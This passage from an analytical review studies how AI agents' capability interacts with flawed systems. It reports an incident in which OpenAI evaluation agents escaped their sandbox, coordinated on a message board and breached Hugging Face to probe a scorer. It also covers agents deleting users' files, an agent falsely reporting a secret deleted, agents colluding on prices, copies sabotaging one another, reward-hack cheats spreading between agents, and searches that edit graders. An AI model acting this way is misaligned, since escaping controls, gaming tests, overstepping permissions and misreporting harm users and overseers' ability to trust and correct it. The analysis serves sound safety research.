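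The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the evaluation would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the right vulnerability. OpenAI's version did not check this. METR had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The labels overlap, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

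That mistaken belief complicates the link between capability and damage. A less thorough agent might have submitted the string, cheated successfully and stopped. These agents were capable enough to anticipate a stricter scorer but did not know that it was missing, so they kept looking for a way past it for days, even though nothing they took from Hugging Face could have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. In the formula's terms, n was high and a was low, although METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, which is a concern because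 the same model had taken part in the attack.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale, but that it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. These percentages don't establish that persistence, rather than size, made the difference, because calculating each model's rate of involvement requires knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. The research model had also trained during a period when agents were already passing notes through the same internal service, so it differed from GPT-5.6 Sol in more than persistence.

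OpenAI got better evidence by varying the models' reasoning effort. The more effort it allowed, the more likely an agent was to end up on the message board. Alignment training was the same at every level of effort, so it cannot explain the trend. But an agent that works for longer also has more time to come across the board, so the rate would rise with effort even if the agent's willingness to join never changed. The trend therefore supports the first contribution, reaching the gap, but is little evidence about the other two. OpenAI concludes that persistence "can amplify misalignment".

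Once one agent had found a way in, others could copy it. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents did, so what the group could access depended on its most successful member.

### Ordinary accidents

Most damage by agents involves no coordinated attack. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their file access. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the scaffold in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Many reports had more than one cause.

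Greater capability should prevent some of these accidents. In 27 reports, the model understood the task but used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's entire home directory, because the command line treats an unquoted tilde as shorthand for that directory. A more skilled agent would probably have known this. In another 50 reports, the agent went beyond its task, and it is less clear that greater skill would prevent this. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

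In 28 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context. When a session grows too long, the scaffold condenses the earlier text and can lose a rule such as "never touch this folder". Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because the model can't follow a rule that is no longer in its context. OpenAI's long-running model had a related problem: it remembered instructions poorly, and training helped. But when the scaffold has deleted an instruction, the scaffold itself needs fixing, for instance by adding standing rules back after each condensation. Persistent agents should run into this flaw more often, since only long sessions need condensing.

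Users contributed to some of these accidents by loosening permissions. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One user turned off deletion protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully undo.

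These reports show that an agent with wide permissions can do serious damage by mistake, even when it does not persist or try to get past a barrier. They cannot show whether the risk per task rises or falls with capability, because they leave out uneventful sessions and the number of agents in use grew enormously over the two years.

*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent whose reaction was out of all proportion to the problem. In the study, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and unrestricted access to the command line, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives, proposed what it called a "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation. The researcher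 approved, and Ash wiped its own email set-up, which had taken its owner a long time to install. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server.

A weaker agent might not have found a way to wipe the local set-up. A stronger one might have known that doing so wouldn't delete a message from the server, or suggested changing the password. The case therefore fits an agent of middling ability, one that could carry out a drastic action but not predict its effect. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model at the time. It showed little persistence of its own, since the researcher kept pressing it, and Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely acted without human direction. Their study set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do.

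### Disposition, security or capability

One could object that the blame belongs to the Hugging Face agents' bad dispositions and OpenAI's poor security, not to capability. A good deal of evidence supports the point about security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May. On June 27, an alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI concedes that it wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning on these evaluations, and estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

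Even a basic flaw can do more harm as agents improve. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and it held until agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses. The point about security matters more for the remedy, because closing the gap protects against every agent that would have used it, whatever its ability or intentions. But it does not protect against everything. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, enforcement outside the model stopped the harm from overstepping, but agents could still misreport their own state.

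There is also strong evidence that disposition matters. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. The model has the same abilities in both settings, so ability alone doesn't produce the behaviour. Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found that a training run that fed into the research model had rewarded probing of the surrounding infrastructure, and that this probing became more common over the run.

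The same pattern appears in ordinary work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent products on harmless requests and counted actions that went beyond them. Within one product, changing the model altered the rate of such actions by up to 15.9 percentage points. Removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 points, an effect about as large as that of changing the model.

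Capability is still part of the explanation, because an agent willing to exploit a gap has to find it first. The training that rewarded OpenAI's research model for probing also made it persistent, so it changed more than the model's disposition.

Comparing the model with weaker ones under the same permissions could separate these effects, but only if the comparison recorded each stage. In an invented example, a weak agent reaches a gap in 2% of runs, uses it half the time and then does 1 unit of harm. A strong agent reaches it in 60% of runs, uses it a tenth of the time and then does 5 units. The expected harm per run is 0.01 units for the weak agent and 0.30 for the strong one. If a test placed both agents directly at the gap, the strong one would be one-fifth as likely to use it, and the expected harm from each would be the same, 0.5 units. The test would miss the thirtyfold difference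 in expected harm per run, which comes entirely from how often each agent reaches the gap.

The experimenter would therefore need to run the agents both from the ordinary start of the task and from the gap. Each agent should be allowed to continue until it gives up, because a short time limit would hide the effect of persistence. As with cheating rates, the tasks should be ones where every model gets stuck about equally often.

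A low rate of overstepping among weaker models would not settle the question either. *OverAct* (2026) counts the tool calls that agents make beyond a user's literal request. In its tests, DeepSeek-v3 overstepped less than the other models but also completed fewer tasks, and a model that does less overall will look restrained. The comparison would support amplification only if the weaker models tried to get past the barrier and failed, or got past it and did less. If they recognised the same opening and chose not to use it, the models would differ in disposition. METR's records are not enough to distinguish these cases, because nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had already found the message board.

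## Many capable agents in one flawed system

When several agents share a system, each must also deal with what the others do, and a rule that works well for one agent can fail for many. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

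Each agent had good reason to ask so often, because the others were doing it too. The flaw was in the shared rules, which set no limit on how often agents could ask. This flaw is harder for an agent to compensate for than a wrong test. An agent that saw the congestion and asked less often would lose its place and barely shorten the queue, so asking less often works only if most agents do it.

### Seven agents and two slots

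This example, which is not from the studies below, illustrates why it matters whether agents think alike. Seven agents share a resource with two slots. In each round, every agent requests a slot with probability 2/7, so demand averages two slots. The system overloads when more than two agents request a slot in the same round. If the agents decide independently, that happens in about 32% of rounds.

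Now suppose that three of the agents reason alike, and so do the other four, so that the agents in each group either all request a slot or all hold back. Average demand is still two, but either group alone exceeds the available slots. The system avoids overload only when both groups hold back, so it overloads in 1 − (5/7)² of rounds, or about 49%. With four slots and the same request probability, it overloads only when both groups request slots in the same round.

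| How the agents decide | Overload, two slots | Overload, four slots | Average requests beyond capacity per round, two slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 32% | 2% | 0.46 |
| Blocs of three and four | 49% | 8% | 1.02 |
| One bloc of seven | 29% | 29% | 1.43 |

Seven agents acting as a single bloc overload two slots slightly less often than independent agents do, but in each overload all seven compete for those two slots. The frequency of overloads therefore doesn't fully measure the damage.

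Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the general relationship. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of total demand A is:

**Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

In the example with two blocs, 9 of the 21 pairs of agents belong to the same bloc, so the average correlation is about 0.43 and the variance is about 3.6 times what it would be for independent agents.

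Greater capability could raise ρ, because agents that read the same history and reason well about it may all reach the same conclusion. If they all conclude that a slot will be free, it won't be. The economist W. Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994, using the example of a bar that people want to visit only when it isn't crowded. Agents built on one model can also make very similar choices when nothing pushes them to do so. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models.

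### Scarce and ample capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied the same kind of competition with seven language models sharing between one and six slots. The models were tiny, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In each round, a model read the recent demand as a string of numbers and predicted the next one. Outside code turned that prediction into m, the probability that demand would fit the capacity. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, which determined how far it followed the prediction. It then requested a slot with this probability:

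**dm + (1 − d)(1 − m)**

If the forecast gives an 80% chance that demand will fit, an agent with d = 1 makes a request 80% of the time. An agent with d = 0 does the opposite of what the forecast suggests, so it makes a request only 20% of the time.

Johnson compared populations with and without three features: a mixture of different models, learning (which adjusted d in response to results), and a tendency to group with agents of similar disposition. With fewer than four slots, the simplest population, whose members just flipped weighted coins, overloaded the system least. Identical models that learned did worst, because all seven could end up moving as a herd. Mixed models that learned also caused heavy overload. But when there were slots for more than about 60% of the agents, the mixed, learning populations brought overload close to zero. The crossover came when there were about half as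 many slots as agents, and Johnson also found it with 11 and 15 agents.

Group formation had the opposite effect to the other two features. The agents typically split into two groups of three, with one agent on its own. With two slots, this lowered overload by about 12 percentage points compared with mixed, learning agents that formed no groups, because it broke up a potentially larger herd. With ample capacity, it made overload slightly worse. In the illustration above, blocs do more damage with two slots because it compares them with independent agents.

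But the coin-flipping population had an unfair advantage, because its members requested a slot with a probability equal to the number of slots divided by the number of agents, while the other agents knew neither number. Johnson recommends that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations run identical cheap software, but that software would need to know this ratio to do as well as the coin-flipping agents.

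The mixed populations in this study used the same small models whether or not they learned or formed groups. Learning changed a single number, and code outside the models handled the grouping. The more "sophisticated" populations therefore had no better reasoners, and the results concern the make-up of a population rather than the capability of its members.

Mori and Johnson came closer to testing the effect of capability by putting commercial models in a similar game. With four agents and two slots, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, against 31.25% for random choice. This difference may not show that capability amplifies the flaw, because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. Personality alone can produce a larger difference.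 In groups of three large-model agents sharing one slot, overload ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones.

The scoring rule in these games is also a flaw, and it affects even agents that play well. An agent scores a point for requesting when there is room or for holding back when there isn't. Suppose three agents share one slot and each requests it with probability p. The expected number of winners is 3p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, and the system then overloads in 50% of rounds. If p were one third, expected demand would match capacity and the system would overload in 26% of rounds. A group that started at one third and got better at maximising its score would therefore overload the system nearly twice as often.

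A developer who looks only at individual agents' scores can also miss the failure. With one slot, Johnson's group-forming population overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, most of those wins must have come from correctly staying away.

Better coordination among agents can hurt the people a system is meant to serve, such as the buyers in a market. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings.

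### When a team does worse than one agent

Developers often add agents to improve results, for instance by having one check another's work. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested when this helps. They compared 260 configurations across six benchmarks, three model families and five architectures, keeping the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. A team of agents therefore had to share the budget that a single agent could use alone.

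The four team architectures differ in who talks to whom. Independent agents work apart, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debate until they agree. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. A hybrid team adds direct messages between the workers. The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives the average success rates and a measure of how errors spread. The last column, calculated here from the success rates, shows each architecture's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

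| Architecture | Average success | Error amplification in the execution records | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 for independent agents estimates how errors multiply within the record of a run, based on the text the agents produced. It doesn't mean they gave seventeen times as many wrong answers, since the failure rate rose only from 53.4% to 63.0%. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error multiplication had no clear effect of its own on performance, although it appeared to matter more on tasks where a single agent already did well.

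The order of the architectures still makes sense. When agents work independently, no other agent catches a mistake before it reaches the final answer. In centralised teams, an orchestrator can catch it, and these teams left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. More communication also creates new ways to fail. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones.

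The averages conceal large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could examine news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every team did worse than a single agent, which could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent, and success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. With independent agents, it fell to 17.0%.

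A single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Above about 45%, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. On two validation benchmarks, this rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal law. A team can also do worse when the single agent is below the threshold. On command-line tasks, a single agent averaged 34.4% and a centralised team averaged 27.8%.

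Some of this pattern is probably statistical. Each validation benchmark score comes from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way, and a single agent that scores well partly by luck will tend to look better than a team using the same model. High scores also leave less room for improvement. Even so, the rule matters for developers who keep an old team design after upgrading the model, because a team that once helped could start to hurt performance. Stronger models still scored higher under every architecture.

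More recent experiments show that the kind of work matters for newer models too. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Anthropic, by contrast, had 45 agents share a forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. They found 266 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview and 41 with the weaker Opus 4.8. If one agent misses a bug, it doesn't harm another agent's search, so errors have little chance to spread. But the team wasn't clearly more efficient than agents working separately, since both methods cost about the same per vulnerability in the code they had both searched.

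Errors have more chances to spread when agents write software together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but completed few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, but mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high completion rate with real sharing of files. The newer models found ways around the coordination problem, but all the games were bad.

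### How an accepted shortcut spreads

Agents can also pass on ways of exploiting a flaw to other agents, as those behind the Hugging Face break-in did through a message board. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, studied how this happens in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. The agents in these experiments worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles with one faulty test. Software labelled an entry in the team's shared record "accepted" whenever it passed the visible tests, so the faulty test also determined what the team saw as acceptable.

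When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat. The puzzles themselves could explain part of that gap, because agents are more likely to cheat on an easily cheated puzzle both before and after a cheat appears in its record. Vaid therefore planted records and varied their contents. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

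Agents in teams cheated even before there was any cheating to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests was accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Even if each agent cheated independently only 7% of the time, about 69% of 16-agent teams would contain at least one cheat for others to copy.

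Catching a cheat afterwards only partly prevented copying. A note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings worked best when they came early. After a teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no label, compared with 82% if the software had already accepted the cheat. One careful agent can therefore do less for its team if its correct warning arrives after the test has approved the shortcut.

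Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. On one puzzle, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the other puzzle, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single puzzle.

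These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of capability, because most of them used one model. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) compared more models, using agents trained to cheat as the source of the cheats. Most of the weaker open-weight models hardly ever copied the cheats. Several frontier models often did, though another, GPT-5.5, almost never did. Copying a cheat, like finding one, takes both skill and willingness, so some amplification is likely as skill improves.

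A less formal test suggests that leaving a cheat in the code may not be enough to spread it. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack. Mawer attributes cheating more to the rules for accepting work than to the code itself, which fits the effect of Vaid's single sentence about acceptance. Still, if every agent on a project left existing cheats in place, those cheats would remain indefinitely.

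### Withheld help and conflicting orders

Agents can fail to help one another even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave groups of ten identical agents tasks that required information held by other members, and told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Agents lost nothing by sending information, but only the agent that completed a task earned anything. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a perfect policy would have, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Across eight models, capability and results were almost uncorrelated.

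The researchers automated each side of the exchange in turn to find out whether o3 was unable or unwilling to do better. When software answered all requests for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum. When o3 had to answer requests made by software, it reached 15%. The model could evidently do the work but didn't share enough information. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests in ordinary runs but reached only 17% of the maximum when software made the requests, so the automation itself may have changed its behaviour.

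Yadav and colleagues found that a small payment for sharing helped the models that had withheld information. The flaw was that the instruction rewarded the group while the payoffs rewarded individuals. A model that ignored the payoffs would have compensated for it. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic's tests show a marked improvement in sharing information since then. In one test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts each agent held privately favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so dividing the facts reduced accuracy even in the best groups.

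Anthropic's test of conflicting orders provides more mixed evidence about capability. Three copies of a model shared a server, and each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They killed one another's processes, disabled accounts and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. A person who noticed the contradictory orders could have prevented all of this.

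Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or were unfinished after the four hours allowed. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had cleaned up their code and asked a human to decide. But in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. The more capable models were better at making peace but also quick to take control. The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, and on a server that other people depended on, the lockouts could have caused damage before the truce.

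## Noticing, reporting and repairing the flaw

Many of the Mythos 5 agents that called a truce on the shared server also asked a human to decide between their orders. The conflict between those orders had caused the fight, and only a person could withdraw them.

To compensate fully for a flaw, an agent has to complete four steps. It has to notice that something is wrong, then work out that the system is responsible and not its own mistake. It then has to choose between working around the flaw and reporting it. If it attempts a repair, it has to remove the cause without creating a new flaw. In the formula for obeyed flaws, n covers noticing and a covers the later steps. An agent with an independent 80% chance of getting each step right would complete all four only 41% of the time.

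### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately broke agents' tools to measure how often the agents noticed. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel-booking service, and the test software introduced one fault per run. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%.

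The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and in 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. The second figure overstates how often they noticed the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where nothing had been broken, partly because the simulated services produce some errors themselves. A wrong value raised the rate by 32 percentage points over that baseline, about half as much as an error message did. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference.

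Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered no better. If reasoning counts as capability, this is evidence against the idea that more capable agents compensate for flaws by noticing them more often, although all six models were well behind the frontier by late 2026. A change of plan is also weak evidence that an agent has understood what went wrong.

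Quiet faults also spread further. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, points out that a partial result, unlike an explicit error, remains available for later reasoning. If a search tool returns half of the relevant records, every later analysis can use that half as if it were the full set, unless the data includes a note about the limitation.

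### Workarounds that hide the flaw

Suppose an agent notices that a pricing tool returns cents but labels them as dollars. It can divide by 100 and carry on, and its own result will be correct. But the people who maintain the tool won't learn about the error, and the next agent may not notice it. If someone later fixes the tool to return dollars while the workaround is still in the agent's notes, the agent's prices will be a hundred times too small.

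The harm from leaving a flaw unreported depends on how long the flaw lasts. In a hypothetical example, 100 runs a day encounter the flaw. Strong agents work around it in 90 of them without reporting it, which leaves 10 damaged runs a day, or 300 in a month. Weaker agents work around it in only 50, but they report it and the maintainers fix it after three days, so the total is 150 damaged runs. An experiment that scored each run separately would miss the benefit of reporting and show a fifth as many damaged runs for the strong agents.

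An agent can often work around a flaw and report it, for example by correcting the price for its own task and telling the user about the error. A report alone is better when the workaround would exceed the agent's authority, as it did when Pan's agent paid from another of the user's accounts. Reporting also requires someone to receive the report. ImpossibleBench, for example, includes an option to flag a task.

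People use workarounds too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents for days at a time in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. OpenClaw mishandled the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which crashed the session. The agents overcame every other technical obstacle, but the researchers had to deal with this one. They made the scaffold restart the agent with a short summary of the error, and it did so 14 times in one run and five in the other. The agent lost some of its accumulated context with each restart. The researchers doubt that this changed the results, and they disclosed the workaround, so readers can judge its effect.

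### Model or scaffold

It can be hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure, even with a full record of the run. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of scaffolds that rewrite their own code, recommends comparing what the model meant to do with what happened. If the model identifies the right repair in its reasoning but the editing tool rejects the format of the change, the scaffold is at fault. If every tool works and every attempt still fails on the substance of the problem, the model has reached its limit, and editing the scaffold would waste effort. The review also advises looking for patterns across many runs, because a single failure may be random.

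In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a statistical approach to the question in their subtitle, "Model or Harness—Who's to Blame?" They tested every combination of four scaffolds and four models on four benchmarks, and used three of those models with the same scaffolds on two more. Each combination attempted every task four times. With some additional systems and conditions, this produced 52,168 runs. For one benchmark, they calculated how much of the variation in average scores was associated with the scaffold, the model, and the particular pairing of the two. They did not assign blame for individual runs.

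That benchmark, LOCA-Bench, has 75 tasks that require an agent to keep track of a lot of text. The scaffold accounted for 67.2% of the variation among 16 average scores, the model for 9.4% and the pairing for 23.4%. This doesn't mean that scaffolds caused two thirds of the failures, and the percentages don't carry over to other work. The same calculation on the published scores for VitaBench, a set of simulated delivery, shop and travel requests, gives about 3% to the scaffold, 86% to the model and 11% to the pairing. On VitaBench, the researchers had disabled the scaffolds' own tools and nearly every run finished normally, so a poor scaffold had fewer ways to do harm.

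Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each run finished properly, meaning that it ended normally with a result that could be graded, right or wrong. A crash suggests a problem with timeouts or the interface, while a normal ending with nothing to grade suggests a problem with submission. But this check can miss serious flaws. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks that run over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 finished properly in every run under Codex and scored 12 out of 100 on average. Under OpenCode it finished properly in only 88% of runs and scored 70. The model could evidently do much of the work, but a developer who had tried only Codex would have seen every run finish properly and blamed the model for the low score.

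A visible problem may not be the cause of a low score. Kimi also scored 12 under a third scaffold, Pi, and in 40.5% of attempts its reasoning included a planned action that it never took. Those attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so the missing actions explain little of the low score.

### From failed runs to an edited scaffold

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, automate both diagnosis and repair with a system called HarnessFix. They first studied the development records of 30 open-source agent projects and drew up a list of typical flaws and repairs for each part of a scaffold. HarnessFix then uses four language-model agents, which work as follows:

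1. The first agent breaks the record of each failed run into steps. It notes what each step did, which earlier information it used, why the scaffold moved on, and which file or prompt controls that behaviour.
2. The diagnosis agent works backwards from the failure, collects suspect steps and decides which were responsible.
3. It then merges diagnoses that share a cause, so that the repair addresses a recurring flaw instead of a single accident.
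4. The repair agent chooses from the list of repairs and writes a specification, which names the files it may change, the files it may not, and the behaviour the scaffold must show afterwards. It writes the patch within those limits.
5. The validation agent checks the patch against the specification and tries it on a separate set of tasks. It accepts the patch only if the flaw does less harm and the scaffold still solves nearly all the tasks it solved before.

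In one failed run, an agent had to request a payment of $54 but left out the recipient's email address. The scaffold hid the resulting error and recorded the step as a success, so the agent declared the task complete although no payment request existed. The specification for the repair required the scaffold to show such errors and to check for evidence of the payment request before letting the agent finish.

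The table shows the share of test tasks that GPT-5 mini completed. The repair did not use any of these tasks. The middle columns give the results with one of the safeguards removed.

| Benchmark | Original scaffold | Repaired, no limits on edits | Repaired, no validation | Full HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 43.3% | 50.6% | 55.6% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
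| AppWorld | 36.7% | 37.4% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 17.6% | 18.6% | 24.5% | 26.5% |

The full system gained an average of 11.4 points across the four benchmarks, compared with 7.5 without validation and 3.3 without limits on what the repair agent could edit. Terminal-Bench had only 34 test tasks, so the gain there was about three tasks.

HarnessFix identified the same responsible step as human annotators in 85% of 80 failed runs, compared with 55% when it worked from the raw record. The misdiagnoses in the remaining 15% are one reason to test a patch before accepting it.

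Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, and each gained between 10.3 and 12.5 points on average. Weaker models did not clearly gain more. If the stronger models had already been compensating for the scaffold's flaws, repairing those flaws should have helped them less, although stronger models may also have made better repairs. When the other four models used the GAIA scaffold that HarnessFix had repaired for GPT-5 mini, they gained 5.5 to 9.5 points, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 from their own repairs. Some flaws evidently affected all the models, while others depended on which model used the scaffold.

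### Fable 5's attempt at a repair

A less structured repair went worse. After two pilots went badly, Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs, then gave Claude Fable 5 the pilot results, the full log and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures. They then gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

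Fable 5 gave too much weight to a single example and swapped rules throughout the scaffold, but none of its changes seemed to address the fundamental problems. In the main runs, the agents still settled on an approach too early. One planned to explore for at least 36 hours but stopped after five.

This is one attempt, which the researchers judged without a score, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The task also lacked most of the support HarnessFix had. Two pilots offer little beyond single examples, whereas HarnessFix could look for recurring causes across 60 GAIA training tasks. Fable 5 also could not easily have tested an edit, because each full run took days. The case is therefore better evidence about repair without such support than about the limits of Fable 5.

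The Opus agents did repair some faults in their environment. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. The crashes made the fault obvious, and the repair was easy to check because the machines either started or didn't. The weaknesses in the research were harder to fix. An AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not rethink the design.

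### Repairs scored by a flawed test

HarnessFix belongs to a wider group of methods that run a scaffold, propose edits and keep the ones that improve results. If the test used to measure those results is flawed, the loop becomes proxy optimisation. Suppose a scaffold solves 50 of 100 problems. One edit adds a check for careless errors and raises the score to 55. Another lets the agent search the project's history, where it finds the accepted repairs, and raises the score to 80. The loop keeps the second edit. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since the edit may have been meant to give the agent useful background.

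The next round of edits starts from the scaffold with the shortcut. An agent that exploits a test on its own affects one run, but an exploit built into the scaffold is available to every later agent, including those that would never have looked for it. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that such searches actively amplify any shortcut the test environment leaves open. They describe searches that produced programs with a stored answer for every visible test, and agents that weakened tests or edited scoring scripts they could access. They recommend removing project histories from test environments, scoring edits on unseen tasks, and keeping the grader, the logs and the permissions where the agent cannot change them.

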